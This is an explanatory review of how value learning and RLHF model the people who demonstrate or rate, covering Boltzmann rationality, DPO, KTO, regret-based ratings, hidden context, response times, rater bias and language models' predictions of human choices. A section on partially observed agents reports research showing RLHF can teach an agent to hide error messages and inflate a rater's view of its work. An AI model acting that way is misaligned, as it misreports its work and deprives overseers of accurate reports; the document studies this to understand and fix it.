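Here φ₁ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, θ₁ is how much the person values that feature, and β₁ is how carefully they attend to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of β₁ and θ₁, so the movements look the same whichever of the two is 0. Using a separate β for each feature is riskier than using a single β, because a mistake in one changes how the robot weighs the laptop against the cup, not just the scale of the rewards.

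Their method first looks for features the person may have neglected. A feature that someone controls carefully should vary little between demonstrations, so the robot compares the variation it sees with simulations of movements that do and don't account for the feature. It also uses a language model to estimate which features a typical person would consider relevant, so that it doesn't ask about things nobody minds. The robot then names the neglected feature, asks the person for new demonstrations that account for it, and gives that feature a high β when interpreting them.

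In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature worked better than the alternatives. When the robot named the feature, the quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 on average after the new demonstrations. It fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far.

These are small changes, and the experiment didn't test the hardest part of the problem. Merker and colleagues told every participant to care about all four features, including the laptop, so the robot never had to find out whether someone was indifferent to one. The robot was also always right about which feature people had neglected. If someone really doesn't mind about the laptop, asking about it could mislead, because the question is a strong hint that they ought to keep coffee away from it.

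### What a complete model of the brain would add

If calibration tasks and questions are too weak, one could imagine far better data. Engineers who study unknown machines distinguish *black-box* knowledge of what a machine does in every situation from *white-box* knowledge of the program that produces this behavior. For a person, a policy is black-box knowledge, and a perfect model of their brain would be white-box knowledge. To read the person's values, the AI needs a third level, *structured white-box* knowledge, in which the parts of the program are correctly labeled as, for example, "belief" or "preference".

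Choosing the simplest explanation works for getting from the first level to the second, as it does in the rest of science, but not for getting from the second to the third, because the same program can be labelled in different ways. Swapping the labels "belief" and "preference" leaves the program unchanged, and so does drawing the boundaries so that almost everything belongs to the part that selects actions. That last labelling is the rule-follower again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it has fewer boundaries to describe.

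Reading the program behind a person's choices can reveal her goal, but only to someone who knows what the program's parts represent. In a hand of poker, Alice has a full house, which is very likely to win, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice matches his bet. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read her program would see whether the calculation used the cards or Bob's behaviour, and could tell which goal she had if they knew which part of the program stood for the cards and which part stood for winning. That is easy in a program with helpful names, but neurons have no such labels.

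One could reasonably object that good labels might emerge without anyone supplying them. Programmers shorten programs by dividing them into reusable parts, and preferences look like a very useful part. When two hockey teams change ends, an observer who knows that each wants to score in the other's goal can predict the second period, while one who has only memorised movements must start again. But the division that makes a program shortest may not be the one people mean by "preference". There may even be no such part, if preferences are something that onlookers calculate from many features of the brain at once. Theorems about planners can't settle this, because it is a question about brains.

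Learning from people's own statements raises a similar problem. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) considers an AI that has read everything people have written about themselves, including the psychology journals. One of the simplest explanations of all this text is that people are perfectly rational and write whatever helps them get what they want, as a dishonest politician does. An AI that accepted this explanation could predict every word of a paper on the planning fallacy without concluding that people make mistakes.

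The way out is to label a few examples by hand, such as "anchoring is a bias" or "people often overlook options they have never seen". In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a handful of these labels is enough to give the AI a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest by reading the journals as information about people. In his pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise because the categories group unlike things together. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The AI would then sort cases correctly when they closely resemble the labelled examples and make mistakes on the rest, and greater intelligence wouldn't help.

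Armstrong didn't say which scenario is more likely. People understand one another easily, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario, but it is weaker than it looks because they do this partly by imagining themselves in the other person's position. An AI would have to separate that ability from the rest of the brain, which raises the labelling problem again.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. The student goes out in the first week but, when asked, approves of starting early. If the student's wants and beliefs are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This comparison needs no theory of procrastination, but it doesn't identify whether the behaviour or the stated approval is biased. The student may be weak-willed when going out, or may be telling the questioner what a good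 student is supposed to say. The commenter accepted that some labelling would still be necessary, and thought that only experiments could show how much the comparison would reduce it.

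## What does RLHF assume about the people who give feedback?

To fit a reward model to the choices of raters, the people who compare a chatbot's replies, developers need a formula for how a choice depends on how good the replies are. This formula serves as the planner, though developers don't usually think of themselves as modelling how people plan.

### From choices to a reward model

The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. One can rewrite it so that it depends only on the gap in reward:

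P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Developers usually set β to 1 and look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities, so each comparison adds

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If the reward model scores reply A 1 point higher than reply B, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 73%. The loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B. If raters choose A 73% of the time, a gap of 1 point gives the lowest average loss. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

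This loss assumes a particular kind of rater. All of the rater's judgements come from a single scale of value, so the rater must already have a fixed rate for trading wit against accuracy. The chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in value between the two replies, so two tax calculations are as easy to mix up as two limericks that differ by the same amount. The rater sees everything that matters about both replies, and β is the same for every rater, prompt and time of day.

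A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), skips the separate reward model but keeps this rater. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the result behind it. If κ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the chatbot that best trades reward against drift gives reply y with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/κ) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = κ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + κ log Z. The last term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

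loss = −log σ(κ log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − κ log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Developers can now train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. This changes how they store the reward, but they still make the same assumptions about the rater.

Learning from comparisons still requires the same assumption as learning from demonstrations. *Reward-rational choice*, the framework of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, covers both. It models a person as picking from a set of options, where each option stands for the outcomes the person expects from it, and the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each pick. Someone demonstrating a task picks from everything they could have done, while a rater picks from two replies.

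### Judging results or decisions

Before RLHF was used in chatbots, it was mostly used for games and simulated robots, with raters comparing short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assumed that raters judge each clip by adding up the rewards within it. This is odd when the reward comes after the clip ends. If the student with the deadline gets a reward only for the finished paper, an afternoon of writing and an afternoon in bed both add up to 0, yet most raters would prefer the writing.

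Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results,

regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position)

Suppose a vehicle gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so a rater who sums rewards would be equally likely to pick either. But the regrets are 0 and 4, so a rater who follows the Boltzmann formula for regret would pick the first clip 98% of the time.

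Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited judgements, those based on regret reveal which policies are best, while those based on summed reward may not. For example, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 changes the best plan from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. But comparisons of summed reward between clips of equal length stay the same, because both totals rise by the same amount.

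To test whether people judge by regret or by summed reward, the researchers taught 50 online participants the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The regret model predicted these comparisons better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing. It also led to near-perfect driving more often when samples were small, though both models did so every time when samples were large.

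The regret model also makes the demanding assumption that the rater knows what the best behaviour would have been. A rater who shares the student's belief that papers take two weeks will assign no regret to a clip of the student going out a month before the deadline.

If developers fit the summed-reward model to people who judge by regret, the number they learn for each action is its shortfall from the best action, not its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that it matters less for ordinary chatbots, because their raters mostly judge single replies, where the differences between the models largely disappear. The differences would return in training on long tasks, where a rater sees only part of the work.

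### Losses that loom larger

Ethayarajh and colleagues questioned RLHF's assumptions about how people value gains and losses. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with gambles, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain, with both measured from a reference point. That point can't be inferred from comparisons between replies, because someone disappointed by both replies makes the same choice as someone delighted with both if the gap in value between the replies is the same.

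Their method, KTO, learns from replies individually labelled "good" or "bad" instead of from comparisons. It measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to give a reply, subtracts a reference level based on how far the chatbot has drifted overall, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school maths problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%.

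This is good evidence for KTO as a training method, but weak evidence about raters. By default, KTO gives good and bad examples equal weight, so it has no loss aversion. After correcting for unequal numbers of examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good ones between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the bad, which is if anything the opposite of loss aversion. The "gains" and "losses" are changes in the chatbot's own probabilities, which raters never see. In an earlier test, an older training method given only +1 for every preferred reply and −1 for every rejected one did about as well as DPO on all but the largest model. The shape of the loss function may make training work better regardless of what raters are like.

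### Many raters on one scale

A reward model's input normally doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from this input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and don't want to hear about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students.

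As an invented example, suppose that information about the grant is worth 1 less than some other reply to 80% of users, and 10 more to the other 20%. On average, it is worth 1.2 more. But if everyone picks the reply they prefer, the information about the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, lower. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

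Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with many possible replies, the fitted rewards rank them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every reply. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Under Borda count, a rater who understands the system may also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

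Their partial remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of values for each reply. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version of the new model did so on 13% when it scored each reply near the bottom of its range, and it lost only two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. Without that pessimistic scoring, the figure rose to 32%, worse than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from siding with whichever raters objected most, which is reasonable for dangerous requests but would make little sense for harmless ones, such as a request for a limerick.

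### What hesitation reveals

If people's choices can't show how strongly they feel, how long they take to choose might. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence builds up in random steps, with an average drift v towards the better option, and the person chooses when the total reaches a boundary b on either side. The drift is the gap in value between the options, and the boundary is how much evidence the person wants before deciding. The chance of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), so without the response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with 2b in place of β.

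If we record decision times as well as choices, we can distinguish two people who choose cake equally often. Suppose one likes cake a lot but chooses carelessly (v = 1, b = 0.5), and the other likes it mildly but chooses carefully (v = 0.5, b = 1). Both choose cake 73% of the time. But the average decision time in this model is (b/v) × tanh(bv), so the careful person takes four times as long.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues apply this to crowds of anonymous raters. They weight each choice by a function of how long it took and prove that, if the boundary is known, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the raters' average preference, even if each rater makes only one choice. In the Pell Grant case, quick choices by the few who badly need the information would count for more than slow choices by the many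 who barely mind it. Their method can also estimate the boundary from the fastest responses. On synthetic data and an existing dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, it did as well as a method that was given the boundary, while a method using choices alone stayed biased.

The main result requires everyone to share the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge is equivalent to the old assumption that everyone has the same β. The model also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If one rater's impressions are noisier than another's, someone using the method will wrongly infer that this rater cares less. Using response times therefore replaces an assumption about people's choices with one about the mental process behind them, though psychologists have at least tested the drift-diffusion model extensively in the laboratory.

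*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about response times. It ranks choices from fastest to slowest only within groups where the times are comparable, such as choices by the same rater, and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two options when the choice was faster. In simulations, it needed only 61 to 83% as much data to match the Bradley–Terry model. But the response times were simulated too, and the tests on language used agreement between raters instead. Standard feedback datasets don't yet record response times, and raters comparing chatbot replies would spend much of that time reading.

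### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater who judges an AI agent often sees a summary or a log rather than everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that such a rater uses what is visible to form beliefs about what happened, then chooses by the Boltzmann formula according to the expected reward. Under this model, RLHF trains the agent to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

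In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −7, and not trying 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried, and so values the log at −3.5, the average of −7 and 0. This is higher than the −5 for a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide its failures even though a hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes.

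Lang and colleagues prove that, when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, an agent that RLHF leads to a suboptimal policy must do at least one of two things. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes the rater overestimate its work more than an optimal policy would. In *overjustification*, it gives up too much real performance to stop the rater underestimating it, like a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The same analysis applies to DPO.

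One possible fix is to build the rater's beliefs into the reward model, which produced the best policy in three of four small simulations. The fourth failed because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons between logs can show whether the rater minds the suppression. Where the logs leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But the method still requires finding out what raters believe about the parts they can't see.

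### Tired raters

Fatigue and distress could affect feedback too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer different replies, perhaps ones that offer quick and intense emotional validation. If such shifts were random and independent, they would average out over a large dataset, but shared working conditions could push many raters the same way. Suppose rested raters pick a careful reply over a soothing one 60% of the time and exhausted raters 40%. If exhausted raters supply three quarters of the labels, the soothing reply wins 55% of comparisons. Checking whether raters agree with each other wouldn't catch this, because raters who share a bias can still agree.

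Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but they haven't measured the effect. Most public evidence of strain is about people who moderate harmful content, and much less is about people who rank chatbot replies.

### Turning β down when a choice looks biased

Instead of modelling each departure separately, one could give every comparison its own β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, does this with a language model as judge. The judge reads the prompt, the replies and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

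β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where logistic is the same function as σ, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05. At the start of training, when the two replies have equal rewards, the first choice moves the reward model about twenty times as much as the second. The experiments used sharper settings, with k at 30 for one dataset and 100 for the other, so β worked almost like an on-off switch.

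The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question. In a famous puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and tend to say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps a high β. When the researchers scored only how likely the question was to cause a mistake, accuracy fell to 9.4%, about the same as with no adjustment.

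They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases after the researchers left out social stereotyping. For each question they paired the correct answer with a biased one, and simulated raters who usually chose the biased answer, by default three times for every correct choice. They fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train a language model. On CogBias, the trained models gave the correct answer this often:

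| Biased choices for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Random number | 49.3% | 83.7% |

The same model without this training scored 42.4%. On BRU, using the judge's β gave 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed values of β. The 49.2% was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model's score, but with only 21 test questions, that improvement could be due to chance. A second model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Training on CogBias did not significantly change scores on a separate test of truthfulness.

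With three biased choices for every correct one, no fixed β could have put the correct answer ahead. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(3)/β in favour of the biased answer, so changing β changes the size of the gap but not its direction. If biased choices get a β of 0.05 and correct ones 0.95, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.5, even with the same three-to-one split.

This also means that the results depend on how well the judge detects each bias. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 points over the fixed-β model for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which its scores were systematically backwards, and reversing those scores. They chose k and θ to separate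 the correct answers from the biased ones on a validation set.

The normative assumption therefore comes from the judge's idea of bias and the benchmark's answer key. The formula would work just as well with a judge who considered caution a bias and recklessness good sense. Relying on the judge is harmless in the Linda problem, because probability theory settles the answer, but not for someone who refuses a fair bet because losing hurts, or for the student who may truly enjoy the last-minute rush. The researchers recognise the risk of paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational, but somebody had to decide what the rational answer was in those experiments too.

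These tests had no human raters, so it is still unclear how well a judge would spot biases in ordinary feedback, where nobody has written the biased answer in advance. A low β also makes the reward model ignore a choice without using the direction of the mistake, which Chan and colleagues found can be informative when the bias is known.

### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing the raters to suit the preference model. They taught people the rewards in a delivery game, then pushed them to judge clips either by summed reward or by regret. Displaying the relevant number beside each clip brought people's choices closer to the intended model. This was only a proof of concept, because anyone who can calculate that number already knows the rewards.

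Training people to work out the number themselves is more practical, and in groups of ten it also shifted their choices towards the intended model. The benefit for the learned rewards was mixed. Training in regret led to near-perfect driving more often than no training, but training in summed reward gave comparatively poor results. When people moved to a new game, those taught to sum rewards still did so, while those taught regret used it no more than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired, and people in that group did report more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question given to raters helped in some settings but not all.

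The approach is appealing because it makes the assumption about raters more accurate without complicating it, and because a company can train the raters it pays. But the company can't train a user who clicks a thumbs-down in irritation. As in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration tasks, the experimenters also gave all the participants a score to pursue, so the experiments can't show whether trained raters would report their own values more faithfully or just more uniformly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people who know an AI will learn from their answers sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. A reward model that treats those answers as preferences would be wrong about what even a perfectly consistent rater prefers.

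## Do language models already know enough about people?

When a student tells a chatbot that their thesis is due on Friday and they have written two pages, the chatbot answers without a hand-coded planner. Its developers first trained it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people's plans, excuses and regrets. If that training taught it how people go wrong, it may already have largely solved the modelling problem that earlier methods faced.

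### Guessing who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why predicting text should lead a model to guess at the writer. What people write next depends on what they believe and what they are trying to do, so a good prediction has to take both into account:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(next words | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

where the sum runs over the kinds of people who might be writing. Nobody programs this sum into a language model. Andreas argues that training on text sometimes produces internal states that do roughly the same job.

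His simplest illustration is an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a second set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements by one unnamed author. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. After one statement from A, the odds are 2 to 1 that the author believes only A, because an author who believes everything would pick from A only half the time. After five statements from A, the odds are 32 to 1.

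Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote what. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. That is the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement, because one in sixteen authors who believe every statement would write five from the same set by chance. Andreas then set the network's internal state to its average for articles by A authors, and 89% of the time it produced what an A author would write, so the state that identifies the author also controls what the network writes next.

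Something similar happens with real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value distinguished favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

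Language models can also attribute mistakes to people. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. If Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. If Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and added that this was incorrect. The model thus marked the belief it gave Pat as false, which a record of Pat's behaviour does not do.

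### Mistakes as data

This suggests a hopeful answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. They proved that behaviour doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes, but people also write down what they think of behaviour. They complain about things they wish they hadn't bought, and tell their friends that two weeks won't be enough for a thesis. They also agree about many cases. For example, almost nobody who knew about the man's doorknobs at home thought he meant to trap his co-worker. A model that predicts such writing well must have learned a lot about what people call a mistake, and it can apply this to cases nobody has written about. Even if human judgements of bias are as complex as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a network with hundreds of billions of parameters is large enough to represent them.

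This argument deserves to be taken seriously because it reduces the normative assumption from a whole theory of human planning to one instruction: treat as mistakes what people call mistakes.

The data don't contain that instruction, though. The encyclopedia network learned the views of A authors and B authors equally well, and nothing in the articles is a reason to prefer either, so Andreas had to choose which state to put the network in. He points out that we have no reason to expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to have its own belief about any particular statement.

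Suppose 70% of the people who write about last-minute work call it a failing and 30% say they enjoy it. A well-trained model will reproduce that split. But the 70% is the share of these writers who disapprove, not the probability that a particular student is making a mistake by working this way. Someone still has to decide whether the student, the majority or the psychologists who study procrastination should judge that.

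Somebody also has to decide that these judgements should affect what the AI does. A con artist may predict very well what victims will regret, and use that knowledge to rob them. Armstrong had a similar worry about an AI that has read the psychology journals. Developers supply the step from "people call this a mistake" to "help them avoid it" by training the model to act as a helpful assistant. The language model that judged raters' biases also needed outside guidance, which came from a benchmark's answer key.

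Most people would readily accept the instruction for late papers and jammed doors. It gives little guidance where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, they disagree about whether someone who turns down a favourable bet because losing hurts is making one.

### Do the models expect too much of people?

Even with the instruction settled, a model's picture of people might be wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose in nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher average payout". People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.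 When the researchers asked about monkeys instead, the predictions became less rational and closer to people's real choices.

Part of the gap could come from how the question was asked. A forecaster who has to name one choice does best to name the more common one every time, which makes the forecasts more consistent than people's actual choices. But the models' answers were only slightly less rational when they were asked what share of people would pick each gamble, so this can't be the whole explanation.

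A second test was closer to value learning. The models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets for it, for example, is stronger evidence than giving up one. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were close to the ranking produced by assuming Boltzmann rationality and applying Bayes's rule. Liu and colleagues connect this to a finding from psychology that people overestimate how rational others are. A model can therefore agree almost perfectly with people about what somebody wants while both are wrong, as Gershman and colleagues' participants were when they underestimated habit.

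Studies of newer models mostly reach similar conclusions, although many test what the models choose rather than what they predict people will choose. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used models in place of people in experiments on ordering stock and forecasting demand. The models overreacted and underreacted in the same situations as people, but on average their decisions were closer to the best ones. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models' choices tracked the average payout of a gamble much more closely when step-by-step thinking was switched on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players pay into a common pot. People paid in less in later rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

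Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but they often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. If the models' predictions about people follow the same pattern, they will be worst for mistakes like the student's, a false belief about time.

A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) offered 12 models a choice between standard and premium versions of everyday products. One theory of human choice says that calling the purchase a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Cues of this kind made the average model more than twice as likely to pick the premium version, as the theory predicts. But the model became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price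 in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Someone who saw only the choices would have concluded that the models weigh quality and price the way the theory says people do.

### What assistant training does to the knowledge

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of prediction. It uses transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, and measures the probability a model gives to what each person did. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, have improved at this with each generation. The further training that turns them into assistants made them worse in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

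These losses are small, but they matter for persona inference because the training that makes a model useful seems to remove some of what pretraining taught it about how people behave. Binz and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers overwrites what the model had learned about people's mistakes. Reasoning tasks showed some of the largest losses, which fits this explanation.

The researchers also gave the model a description of each participant, with details such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This changed the quality of the predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations either way. The transcripts already included the person's earlier answers, which may have left little for a description to add. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model can predict an individual well just because it has these details.

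*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on inferring people's traits from their answers, as well as on predicting behaviour. Claude Opus 5 did best on individuals. Given a person's answers to all the other questions in a personality questionnaire, it predicted the missing answer 49% of the time. Given only the personality scores, it guessed the person's age with an average error of 9.1 years. The age task doesn't test knowledge of preferences, and some of the error must come from people being unpredictable.

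More worryingly, the predictions of the leading general-purpose models had only 53 to 70% of the spread of real people's answers. An assistant that underestimated how much people differ would serve the typical student, who wants to finish on time, well enough, but it would tend to mistake the rare student who loves the final rush for a typical one.

### Leaving the inference to Bayes's rule

Language models can generate many goals a person might have, but they are less reliable at updating their guesses as evidence comes in. Inverse planning updates correctly but needs somebody to list the possible goals, so several researchers have combined the two.

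In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in restaurants. As the person walked about, GPT-4o estimated how likely each possible move would be under each hypothesis, and these estimates were combined using Bayes's rule to update the probability of each hypothesis. The person set off from a room where they could see an open Chinese restaurant, went far enough to see that the Japanese one was closed, and came back to eat Chinese food. The natural reading is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese second. This hybrid method raised the probability of that reading from 5% to 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason in steps. Two more elaborate prompting methods raised the probability that the person liked Chinese food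 best, which is the mistake of inferring a value from the final action alone.

When the person turned back even though the Japanese restaurant was open, the hybrid cut the probability of that reading to 0.3%. It gave 41.8% to three hypotheses in which the person had no firm favourite. But all 20 hypotheses were about tastes, so none covered the possibility that the person had given in to temptation, as Alice did on her way to the café.

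*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. The model reads a description of the situation, looks at pictures of someone moving around, and writes a formal model of the surroundings and the person, including which goals, beliefs and costs are possible. An algorithm descended from sequential inverse plan search then infers what the person probably wants or believes. The table gives the correlation with human observers' judgements for the language model alone (Gemini 2.0 Flash), OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and the hybrid built on Gemini.

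| What the observer has to judge | Gemini alone | o3 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which food trucks a student believes are there | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Which food truck the student wants | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How much an astronaut values each package | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| How hard the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Which gem a player wants, if each key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
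| Which gem a player wants, if keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Most of the hybrid's advantage over an unaided language model comes from the Bayesian step. When Ying and colleagues had Gemini write the formal model and then answer the question itself, without that step, it did much worse than the full hybrid on every task. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the gap between hybrids and unaided models may now be smaller.

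The hybrid still relies on an old assumption about people. Its planner uses the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1, and it requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with what they have seen. The language model fills in the goals and beliefs, but the researchers chose the structure they fit into, which leaves out habit and temptation. It would poorly fit a student who has seen every paper take five weeks and still allows two.

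Gelpí and colleagues' hybrid uses GPT-4o's estimates of what the person would do instead of such a formula. Liu and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4o, expect people to be more rational than they are. Any such error in the estimates carries through Bayes's rule into the conclusion. Neither hybrid has been tested on recovering what a real person wanted. Ying and colleagues scored theirs by agreement with human observers, reasoning that these questions have no known right answer.

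### Centaur and its critics

If assistants expect too much rationality, one could train a model on what people actually do. In 2025 a team led by Marcel Binz published Centaur, which they made by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101. Psych-101 is a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur reads an experiment's instructions and a person's choices so far, then predicts the next choice. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than cognitive models that psychologists had built for those tasks.

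Some of this carries over to new tasks. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's predictions were better by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data, which shows that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies of programmers reading code. Centaur's answers were closer to the programmers' than Llama's were, although nothing in Psych-101 resembles reading code. In BehaviorBench, Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at reproducing the spread of human behaviour but 18th at predicting individuals.

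Other researchers suspected that Centaur might be using a shortcut, such as having learned that people tend to repeat their choices. They reported that it kept most of its accuracy on a few experiments when they removed the instructions or everything except the earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026) examined this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using smaller models that they trained on the same data. They replaced what people saw and what happened to them with generic placeholders, but kept the layout and the earlier choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them below chance, so the models were using the content of the experiments, at least on the tasks tested.

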